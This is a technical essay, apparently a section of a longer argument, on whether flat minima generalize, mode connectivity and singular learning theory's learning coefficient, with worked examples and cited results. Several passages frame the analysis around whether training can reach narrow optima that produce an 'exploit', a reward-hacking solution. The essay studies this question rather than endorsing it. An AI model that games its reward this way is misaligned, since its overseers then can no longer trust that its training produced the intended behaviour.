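Keskar and colleagues popularized the idea that flat minima generalize better with experiments published in 2017. Networks trained with large batches ended at sharper minima and did worse on new data than those trained with small batches. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found the same pattern on small image benchmarks. After large-batch training, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 11.8 times higher, and the gap between training and test accuracy was 1.61 percentage points larger. However, batch size changes the noise throughout training, so these comparisons can't show that flatness caused the better generalization. Fan and colleagues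 found that larger basins went with higher test accuracy when they varied the batch size, but the trend reversed when they varied the amount of training data.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, aims at flatness directly. Each update has three stages:

1. Compute the gradient and move the weights a short distance ρ uphill.
2. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
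3. Return to the original weights and take a downhill step with the second gradient.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) approximately minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, and takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), SAM raised an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.0% to 79.4%, and from 88.6% to 90.8% when the training images included random crops and rotations. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that SAM generally produced flatter detectors of faked speech, and that flatter detectors tended to make fewer errors on five of six datasets that differed from the training data.

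### One function at many levels of sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) based their objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* on a property of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

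A network with two weights is enough to show the effect on sharpness. It computes b × ReLU(ax), and its only training example has input 1 and target 1. For positive a, the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Every point on the curve ab = 1 has zero loss, and all the points with positive weights compute the same function. On the curve, the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and a² + b² across it.

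| Weights (a, b) | Sharpness | Loss after raising b by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.005 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.02 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.5 |

The sharpness grows without limit as a increases, but the network's answers never change.

Dinh and colleagues prove that the same happens in larger ReLU networks. In a two-layer network, the scaling divides the curvatures within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². Rescaling can therefore turn any minimum with a non-zero Hessian into an equivalent one that is arbitrarily sharp. Ignoring a few sharp directions when measuring flatness doesn't solve the problem, because rescaling can make at least r − m eigenvalues arbitrarily large at once, where r is the number of non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian and m is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

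Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small neighbourhood, but rescaling makes this measure unreliable too. Rescaling can shrink a layer's weights until a move within the neighbourhood sets them all to zero, which makes the network ignore its input. At (a, b) = (10, 0.1), a move of 0.1 can bring b to zero and raise the loss to 0.5, whereas at (1, 1) no move of that length raises the loss above about 0.011.

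Basin volume has the opposite problem, because it is infinite for every minimum and so cannot distinguish between them. Rescaling all the points in a small low-loss box around a minimum moves the box along the valley. If the two layers have the same number of weights, the box keeps its volume, so a single connected region contains infinitely many non-overlapping boxes of equal volume. If the layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling in one direction makes the box's volume grow without limit.

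Dinh and colleagues extend the argument to any change of coordinates. Writing a weight w as 10v makes the curvature with respect to v 100 times the curvature with respect to w. A curved change of coordinates can flatten one minimum and sharpen another on the same loss surface. They conclude that flatness means little for generalization unless someone first specifies and justifies the coordinates. But the argument proves only that some sharp minima generalize well. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima training has found, those that generalize well have tended to be flatter.

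### Measures that ignore rescaling

One reply is to measure moves relative to the size of each weight. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, allows a weight of 10 to move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. For very small moves, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the magnitudes of its two weights. In the example with a and b, all four entries become 1 everywhere on the curve, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

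*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that adaptive sharpness is also unchanged by the main rescalings in modern image classifiers, but still depends on the overall scale of the outputs. Once a classifier gets every training image right, enlarging all its outputs makes it more confident without changing any answer, and both its cross-entropy loss and its adaptive sharpness fall towards zero. To prevent this, some researchers divide the outputs by their standard deviation before measuring sharpness.

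Layer-by-layer rescaling does not affect two other measures. Relative flatness combines the curvatures in a single layer with products of that layer's weights. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on how strongly the loss responds when all the weights grow by the same factor.

A more geometric approach treats all weight settings connected by a symmetry as a single point. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness on the resulting space and proves that this flatness is linked to generalization. For the network with two weights, the space has one coordinate, the product p = ab, and the loss is ½(p − 1)².

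Larger networks have many more symmetries to remove. According to *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), each hidden unit has its own rescaling, so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 independent ones. Transformers have richer symmetries, as *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) points out. For example, they multiply a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix, and inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the product unchanged. Adaptive sharpness treats each weight separately, so it can still change when weights are mixed this way.

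Even after removing every symmetry, we still have to choose how to measure distance between functions. If the target were 12 instead of 1, the curvature at the minimum would be 1 with respect to p and 144 with respect to log p. The learning coefficient avoids this problem because it stays the same under smooth changes of coordinates.

### How well flatness predicts generalization

Around 2019, Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalization on over 10,000 trained networks. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites their finding that sharpness measures predicted it best. In later tests, which covered more kinds of models and used measures that rescaling can't change, the relationship between sharpness and generalization was much less reliable.

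Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the rank correlation between sharpness, mostly adaptive sharpness, and test error among models with the same design and training data. This correlation is 1 if sharper models always have higher test error and −1 if they always have lower test error. For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the correlation was close to zero or negative, although test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. They also tested 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. On one set of unusual sentences, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlations did not exceed 0.04.

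In 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, flatter networks did consistently worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. The step size may explain this, because a large step size during fine-tuning led to flatter minima but also damaged the general features that CLIP had learned from a much larger dataset. If so, flatness mostly reflected the step size, and a large step size can help or hurt depending on the task.

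The study also covered 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation, sharpness and error were strongly correlated. Across all of them, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the sharpness measure. This could explain some of the earlier successes, which came mostly from small convolutional networks.

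Correlations between flatness and generalization can't show whether the very flattest minima generalize reliably. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied this question on a small synthetic task in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. A two-layer ReLU network learns from 100 examples. If its hidden units have no bias terms (constants added to their inputs), all the flattest solutions provably generalize when there are enough examples.

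When the network has bias terms, one of the flattest solutions memorizes the training data. Each hidden unit responds to a single training example, and the network outputs 0 for the roughly one billion other possible inputs. Sharpness is measured by the trace of the Hessian, which for a perfect fit depends only on how sensitive the outputs at the training examples are to the parameters. The memorizing network and a network with four active units that computes the correct rule both reach the lowest possible sensitivity at every training example. In experiments with this design, SAM found flatter solutions than gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, but SAM's solutions generalized much worse.

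Wen and colleagues then added a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden units' outputs to a fixed overall size. Some of the flattest solutions still memorized the training data, but this time the networks trained with SAM generalized almost perfectly, so something other than low sharpness must have favoured the correct rule. These are toy networks, but the result shows that restricting training to the flattest minima wouldn't guarantee the intended behaviour.

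SAM's success on real images doesn't settle the matter either. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks from the same ten sets of starting weights, with the same order of data, and varied only the training method. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the average results were:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness (higher means sharper) |
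|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmented images | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmented images and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The best networks were also the sharpest by both measures. Part of the difference probably comes from how closely the networks fit the training images. The basic networks classified practically all of these images correctly, while those trained with augmentation and SAM got about 97.7% right. A less complete fit leaves larger losses and gradients, which raise both measures. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, where SAM alone made the networks slightly flatter and more accurate.

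In a simpler experiment by the same team, networks learned to separate two rings of points. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, which avoids the problem of unequal accuracy. Networks trained on closer rings were sharper because the boundary had less room, so sharpness here reflected the precision the task required.

The newest large comparison is more favourable to flatness, but only for a measure that looks well beyond the minimum. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, examined 455 networks in 12 combinations of dataset, design and optimizer. They asked how often a measure puts two networks in the wrong order, judged by the gap between test loss and training loss. Guessing would be wrong half the time. The table gives the results for four designs trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, where batch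 normalization is a common method of rescaling the signals inside a network:

| Design | Adaptive curvature at the minimum | Loss increase under large noise | Large noise and output size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 2.8% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalization | 63.4% | 19.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalization | 56.8% | 17.5% | 3.4% |

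Curvature at the minimum was worse than guessing. Large noise, with a standard deviation of half each weight's magnitude, gave a much better ordering. The last column adds the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. It counts only pairs in which one network is lower on both measures, so it leaves out the harder cases. Output size also accounts for much of the improvement in that column, since combining it with curvature at the minimum gives error rates of 1.2% to 8.2%. Output size is a property of the function, so reparameterization can't change it.

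Even the combined measure ordered 31.3% of pairs wrongly for one design, a wide ResNet without batch normalization trained on CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues also predict a gap in loss, while Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly looked at the error rate. Greater confidence in wrong predictions increases the test loss without changing the error rate, which may be why output size predicts the loss gap so well.

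*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a measure that correlates with the same kind of gap more strongly than the measures it is compared with. The comparison favours this measure because it has an adjustable parameter, and the reported correlations use the value that gave the best result.

The distinction between large and small moves also matters for premise 2. The width of the low-loss region some distance from the minimum seems to predict generalization better than curvature at the minimum does, but the step size limits curvature, not this width. Evidence that solutions in wide regions generalize well therefore doesn't show that the stability threshold selects those regions.

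### Limits on weights and limits on functions

Dinh and colleagues' objection concerns what an observer can infer from sharpness. The stability threshold still applies, because the optimizer takes its steps in the coordinates the engineer chose. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the threshold is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is 100. A run that starts at (10, 0.11), very close to the sharp minimum, reaches weights of about −39 and 55 after four steps and then diverges.

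From a less extreme start, the instability can move the network to a flatter setting that computes the same function. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference a² − b² by

1 − η²(ab − 1)²

A network that starts at (4.6, 0.22) is near a minimum with a sharpness of about 21. It oscillates across the curve ab = 1 in growing swings, and each swing brings a and b slightly closer in size. Eventually the sharpness drops below the threshold of 20, the oscillation dies down, and the network settles on the curve with different weights but the same function as the minimum it started near.

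With very small steps, a² − b² hardly changes during training, so the starting weights determine where on the curve the network ends. The optimizer also matters, because in this example Adam's rescaling of the steps reduces the ratio of the sharpness at (10, 0.1) to that at (1, 1) from about 50 to about 5.

In an example with larger networks, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) compares trained transformers with hand-constructed transformers that compute the same 11 functions. The hand-constructed ones were significantly sharper. They weren't designed to be flat, so the comparison doesn't show how flat a transformer computing these functions can be. But it does show that training can learn a function without coming near the sharp weights that someone might write down for it.

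A step size rules out a function only if every weight setting that computes it is too sharp. Suppose the target in the two-weight example is 12 instead of 1. The minima then lie on the curve ab = 12, and their lowest sharpness, a² + b², is 24, reached where both weights are about 3.46 in size. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20, so gradient descent can't settle at any of them. It could settle at some of them with η = 0.05, which raises the threshold to 40. Xu and colleagues' T_min, the lowest sharpness at which a deep linear network can fit its data, is the same kind of limit.

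The sharpness to compare with the threshold is therefore that of the flattest weights that produce the exploit. A particular network that carries out the exploit may be far sharper.

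## Whether neural network optima are isolated points or connected regions

The flattest weights that produce an exploit matter only if training can reach them, which is easier if solutions form connected regions than if they are scattered points. A network with many more weights than its training data constrain almost never has isolated solutions.

### Counting dimensions

Suppose a network has N weights and must match m numbers exactly. Each number gives one equation, and each equation usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions, just as one equation in three-dimensional space leaves a surface and two leave a curve. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proves that if N is larger than m and the network's outputs vary smoothly with its weights, the weight settings with zero squared error form a smooth set of dimension N − m, though this may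 require an arbitrarily small change to the labels.

If a network has 1,000,000 weights and must match 50,000 numbers, its solution set has 950,000 dimensions. The Hessian at each solution has 950,000 zero eigenvalues and 50,000 positive ones. These solutions aren't isolated, but any of the 50,000 positive curvatures can still exceed the stability threshold.

The set of solutions can also be empty. Cooper shows that solutions exist if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, for certain activation functions. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) says solutions are expected to exist in much narrower networks too, but describes networks of realistic size as the hardest case for the theory.

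The theorem often doesn't apply to language model pre-training. OLMo-2 7B, for example, was trained on more than 500 tokens per weight, so the equations far outnumber the weights. No setting of the weights could satisfy all the equations anyway, because the same words can have several continuations.

### Flat directions from discarded information

The count assumes that the equations are independent. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, considers what happens when they aren't. Each training input has a gradient, which measures how the network's output on that input changes with the weights. A small weight change at right angles to this gradient leaves the output unchanged, to a first approximation. If only r of the m gradients are independent, N − r independent directions leave every output unchanged to the same approximation, which is more than N − m.

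Gradients become dependent when a network discards information that distinguishes its inputs. Suppose the early layers have 30 weights and produce identical activations for 100 inputs. The 100 gradients are then identical in the later weights and differ only in the 30 early ones. Together they span at most 31 dimensions, so the 100 inputs constrain at most 31 directions. The network can fit all 100 inputs this way only if they have the same label. Shared labels are common in classification, but a tiny random change to the labels would make them differ, so the example doesn't contradict Cooper's theorem.

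A direction with zero curvature doesn't always lead to other solutions. If a network with one weight w outputs w² and the target is 0, the squared error is w⁴. The curvature at w = 0 is zero, yet w = 0 is the only solution.

Hebbar expected training to favour solution sets with more dimensions, because they should attract more starting points. But in networks with about 20 weights and 4 training examples, dimension was a poor predictor of which solution training would find. Networks with more spare weights were even less likely to end at solutions with extra flat directions. Hebbar guessed that solutions with fewer flat directions become more available as networks grow, and in the comments named the number of solution sets as the most important factor missing from the account.

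### Continuous symmetries

Symmetries connect solutions even when there are more data points than weights. In a ReLU network without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), layer scaling alone turns each optimum into a continuous family of optima. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) therefore point out in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* that such networks always have infinitely many optima.

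The invertible-matrix symmetries of transformers add many more dimensions. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style language models with 6 layers and 8 attention heads per layer in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. Each head has two matrix products with this symmetry, and the inserted matrix is 64 × 64. The 48 heads together give 48 × 2 × 64² = 393,216 dimensions of equivalent settings.

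These symmetries rule out strictly isolated minima, but they don't determine whether a behaviour is isolated. All the networks on a 393,216-dimensional surface could implement the same exploit, with no path of equally good networks leading from that surface to any other behaviour.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Evidence that different functions are connected comes from work on mode connectivity. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and Draxler and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained networks. A simple version of the procedure is as follows:

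1. Fix two trained networks A and B, and place a third point C halfway between them.
2. Pick a random point on the bent path from A to C to B, and compute the loss there.
3. Take a gradient step that moves C so as to lower this loss.
4. Repeat until the loss is low along the whole path.

The earlier two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² shows why a bend helps. The settings (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both have zero loss, but the loss halfway between them is about 6.2. On a path between them that bends at (0.8, 0.8), the loss never rises above 0.065.

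The loss barrier on a path between two networks is the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of its two ends. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multi-dimensional regions of low loss, rather than just thin paths, that connect many separately trained networks.

Some theorems guarantee a connected region, but only under demanding conditions. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) restates one for networks whose layers become steadily narrower. If the training inputs are also linearly independent, the parameter settings with loss below any given threshold form a single connected region, so there is only one basin. Linear independence requires at least as many numbers per input as there are inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the theorem would cover at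 most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images.

Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay and one output. If the network has more hidden units than training examples, a path leads from any setting of the weights to any global minimum without the loss ever rising. A narrow extreme optimum in such a network would have no barrier around it. Most practical networks are much narrower than this relative to their data.

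### Straight lines and permutations

A straight low-loss path between two optima is a stricter requirement than a bent one. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and colleagues found that if two copies of a network share the first part of training and then continue separately, the straight line between the trained networks tends to have low loss.

Networks trained separately from the start usually fail this test, partly because their hidden units are in different orders. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, so a layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. If two networks detect the same edge with different units, averaging their weights blends units that do unrelated things. As *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) recounts, Entezari and colleagues conjectured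 in 2022 that most pairs of networks trained by SGD would be linearly connected once their units were suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues then developed matching methods that removed the barrier between some image classifiers.

Reordering alone left a loss barrier between transformers, so Theus and colleagues also rotated the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They first matched the weights of the two models, then adjusted the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss at points between them. For small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the barrier from 1.69 to 0, while permutations alone reduced it to 0.45. For the GPT-2-style models, it reduced the barrier from 4.35 to 0.41, while permutations alone reduced it to 1.58.

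Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to larger models by letting both networks move towards a shared alignment. The models are image transformers (ViT) and Pythia language models:

| Model | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 0.66 |
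| Pythia 14M | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |

The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B. A barrier of 0.23 is small next to 4.60, but it still raises perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by about 26%. A high barrier doesn't prove that two models are disconnected, because a better alignment or a bent path might avoid it.

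Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, got much lower loss barriers by aligning networks and joining them with a bent path. For GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights, trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) on five text collections, the barriers fell from 0.26–0.45 on straight lines to 0.04–0.06 on bent paths. They also found a low-loss path between a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon. These results make it likely that ordinary solutions for small language models lie in one connected region, at least if we treat reordered copies as the same network.

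Language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are easier to connect. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this shared starting point the most important factor. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barrier between fine-tuned models grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the reference length. That study used LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to simple changes in the weight matrices and probably kept the models close together. The result is relevant to exploits because reinforcement learning also usually starts from a pretrained language model, although the models in this study learned from examples, not rewards.

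In all these experiments, both ends of each path are networks that training found, so the experiments can't show whether an extreme optimum that training never finds is connected to the optima that it does find.

### Conditions under which isolation returns

Kim and colleagues use an example with two training points to show how a network's width affects whether its optima are isolated. The inputs are −√3 and √3, both targets are 1, and there is a small penalty on the weights. One hidden unit can fit the points with a constant output of about 1. Two sloping units, each responding to one of the points, achieve exactly the same penalized loss, but their combined output at an input of 0 is about 0.5. With one hidden unit, the constant solution is the only optimum. With two, the sloping solution is also optimal but isolated. With three, a continuous path of equally good networks connects the two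 solutions.

Different optimizers can also favour solutions in disconnected regions. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset for a network with two hidden units on which the solutions favoured by AdamW and Muon lie in separate zero-loss regions. Every path between these regions passes through a loss of at least ½.

Weight decay can reduce a continuous family of solutions to a few points. In the two-weight network, adding the penalty 0.005(a² + b²) reduces the zero-loss curve ab = 1 to two minima, where a and b are both about 0.995 or both about −0.995. Each minimum is isolated, but the curvature along the original curve is only about 0.02, so neither is narrow in that direction. A proof that a minimum is isolated is therefore no evidence that it occupies little volume.

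In *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, Milne (2018) proves that all local minima of ReLU networks with weight decay are isolated if they lie in the region where training error and weights are small enough relative to the weight decay penalty. Milne found this condition hard to satisfy for larger networks. The result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' connected optima, because those can lie outside the region.

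Weight decay doesn't remove all the continuous symmetries of a transformer. Applying the same rotation to an attention head's query and key weights changes neither the function nor the penalty, so a head with 64-dimensional queries and keys keeps 2,016 dimensions of equivalent settings. If the weights are discrete, no continuous path connects two solutions, and isolation has to be defined as a minimum number of weight changes between them.

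Optima can also be isolated when the objective covers all possible inputs rather than a finite training set, because the parameters must then satisfy an unlimited number of equations. If only one function is best and the network has no spare units, the best parameter settings may differ only by symmetries. *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network* (2020) studies an objective of this kind, in which one ReLU network learns to imitate another. This objective also has many suboptimal local minima that can trap gradient methods.

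If a reward has no known perfect score, there may be no set of target numbers to match. At a maximum, the slope of the reward with respect to each of the N weights must be zero. This gives N equations in N unknowns, and such systems typically have isolated solutions. But if the reward depends only on m of the policy's outputs, such as its action probabilities in the training situations, all weight settings that produce the same m outputs earn the same reward. With 1,000,000 weights and 50,000 relevant outputs, this would generically leave 950,000 free dimensions. A language model can encounter far more possible texts than it has weights, so this argument doesn't guarantee that its optima are connected.

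Even then, only the exact maximum can be a single point. If the reward varies continuously with the weights, the weight settings whose reward exceeds any lower value fill a region of positive volume around the maximum, though that region may be tiny.

### Different behaviour along a connected path

In Kim and colleagues' example with three units, the output at 0 falls from about 1 to about 0.5 along a path where the objective stays constant. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found a similar change in image classifiers. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images and used its position to indicate the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, while networks trained on the original images used the objects.

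Both kinds of network did well on images with correctly placed boxes, and Lubana and colleagues found curved paths between them on which performance stayed high. When the boxes were in random positions, only the networks that relied on the boxes failed. The straight lines between the two kinds had barriers even after permutation. The team conjectures that two networks that can't be linearly connected, after accounting for symmetries, must rely on different features of the input. They also note that some networks that use different features are linearly connected.

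Two networks can be in the same low-loss region even if one has learned the intended task and the other has learned a shortcut, so a network in a wide, connected region may not behave as intended. A rise in loss along the straight line between the two networks doesn't prove that the shortcut solution is isolated.

The existence of a connected path also doesn't mean that gradient descent will follow it. The path-finding procedure starts with both endpoints, but gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights. If the loss is constant along the path, the slope in that direction is zero, so gradient descent doesn't move along it. If the loss falls by 0.001 per unit of distance and the learning rate η is 0.1, each step moves the weights 0.0001 units along the path, and reaching an optimum 100 units away would take a million steps.

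Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning tests show how training can stay at one end. They took networks trained on data in which 60% of the images had boxes and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. With a small step size, the networks reached 75.8% accuracy on images without boxes. But when the team replaced the picture and kept the box, the networks still predicted the class indicated by the box 90.1% of the time. Because no fine-tuning image had a box, the loss didn't directly penalize using one.

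The team then added two terms to the objective, one rewarding a loss barrier between the new network and the old one, and the other rewarding similar internal activations with and without the box. These terms supplied a gradient that ordinary fine-tuning lacked. The resulting networks chose the box's class only 8.75% of the time, slightly less than chance for ten classes, and correctly classified 74.1% of images without boxes.

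Training can fail to find the best solution even when the objective is suitable. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes a small network built so that some setting of its weights fits a rapidly varying function. Training on that function essentially never reached the global minimum.

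## Degenerate minima in singular learning theory

The quadratic formula for basin volume fails at degenerate minima, where some curvatures are zero. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory has a volume formula that works there too. For an idealized learner, the theory also shows how much lower a solution's loss has to be to make up for a smaller volume.

### The learning coefficient

The blog post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues that the Hessian adds little information about generalization beyond how the network's outputs respond to its weights. A commenter replied that second derivatives are the wrong tool for degenerate minima and gave the loss w²ᵏ as an example. Its curvature at w = 0 is 2 if k is 1 and zero if k is larger, so w⁴ and w¹⁰ have the same curvature there. But w⁴ stays below 0.0001 only within 0.1 of the minimum, while w¹⁰ stays below it within about 0.4.

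Watanabe's formula describes how fast a basin shrinks as its threshold approaches zero. If ε is the threshold, measured from the loss at the minimum, the volume for small ε is

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The formula requires the loss to be analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. A lower λ means that the basin shrinks more slowly and so has more volume at small thresholds. Four simple losses, with weights between −1 and 1, show the possibilities:

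| Loss | Shape of the basin | Volume for small ε | λ | m | Volume at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Short interval | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| w⁴ | Longer interval | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| w₁²w₂² | Cross | 2ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 |

The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, so its basin consists of two valleys that cross at the origin. The loss w₁² on the same square has a single valley, also with a λ of 1/2 but with a volume of 0.04. The cross is more than five times as large because the valleys widen near the crossing, and this widening produces the logarithm in the formula.

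At a regular minimum, where every curvature is positive, λ is half the number of weights. If the loss curves upwards in r directions and the weights can move in all the others without changing it, λ is r/2. A network with 1,000,000 weights that has to match 50,000 independent numbers therefore has a λ of 25,000 at a typical solution, compared with 500,000 at a regular minimum.

The learning coefficient doesn't measure sharpness. At every threshold, the basin of 10,000w² is a hundred times narrower than that of w², but both shrink at the same rate. The higher curvature changes c but leaves λ at 1/2.

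A very sharp minimum can therefore have a low λ. If the loss of a million-weight network is 10,000w₁² and doesn't depend on the other weights, λ is only 1/2. But the sharpness is 20,000, far too high for plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 to converge.

### When a better solution takes over

Watanabe's theory is about a Bayesian learner. After n examples, the learner gives each setting w of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n·L(w)), where L(w) is the average loss per example. The loss must be the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the data, as it is for most language models.

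The total probability of a region around a minimum is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the region's free energy. To leading order,

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

where L is now the loss at the minimum. The second term comes from the volume law. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have a negligible probability, so the volume that counts is the volume at a threshold of about 1/n. This is roughly n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ·log n. The full formula also has a term for the multiplicity, −(m − 1)·log log n, and terms that don't grow with n, which include the effect of curvature.

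A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability. The first term is lower for solutions that fit the data better, and the second is lower for simpler solutions, meaning those with a lower λ. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ is more probable, and its advantage grows with the amount of data. *Patterning* (2026) uses this to explain which of several equally accurate algorithms a Bayesian learner favours.

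Now suppose solution B has a lower loss than solution A, by ΔL, but a higher learning coefficient, by Δλ. B's advantage in fit is n·ΔL and its penalty is Δλ·log n, so B takes over when

n·ΔL = Δλ·log n

If ΔL is 0.001 and Δλ is 1,000, this happens near n = 17 million. After 1 million examples, B's advantage is 1,000 and its penalty is about 13,800, so A is more probable by a factor of about 10^5,600. After 100 million examples, the advantage has grown to 100,000 but the penalty only to 18,400, so B is more probable by a factor of about 10^35,000.

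The theory therefore doesn't exclude narrow optima with a better objective value. Their penalty grows as log n and their advantage as n, so with enough data even a tiny advantage outweighs the penalty, although with a ΔL of 0.000001 this would take about 24 billion examples. Extra sharpness is easier to overcome than extra λ because its penalty doesn't grow with n. Making 1,000 curvatures 100 times larger, for example, adds about 2,300 to the free energy. The theory contradicts step 3 of the four-step argument, that training does not find extreme solutions however well they score, at least for a Bayesian learner.

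### Estimating λ in large networks

Mathematicians know the exact value of λ for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a method for computing it exactly in models with two weights. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and notes that earlier bounds were sometimes far from the known values.

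In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) therefore developed an estimator for trained networks. They apply the volume law only within a small ball around the trained weights, which gives the local learning coefficient. This makes the idea usable for ordinary networks, because training rarely reaches a global minimum, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out. The procedure is as follows:

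1. Record the loss at the trained weights w*.
2. Starting from w*, take many small steps that each combine a gradient step on a batch of data, a pull back towards w* and random noise.
3. Average the loss over these steps, leaving out the early ones.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the result by nβ.

The factor β weakens the influence of the loss on the sampling, and in theory it should be 1/log n. The second step is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Its noise keeps the weights from settling, so they sample the region around w* with probabilities proportional to exp(−nβ·L), apart from the effect of the pull.

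Two of the losses in the table, w² and w⁴, show why this works. If w has a probability density proportional to exp(−nβ·w²), the average of nβ·w² is exactly 1/2, whatever nβ is. For w⁴, the average is 1/4. Multiplying the average rise in the loss by nβ therefore gives λ without measuring volume.

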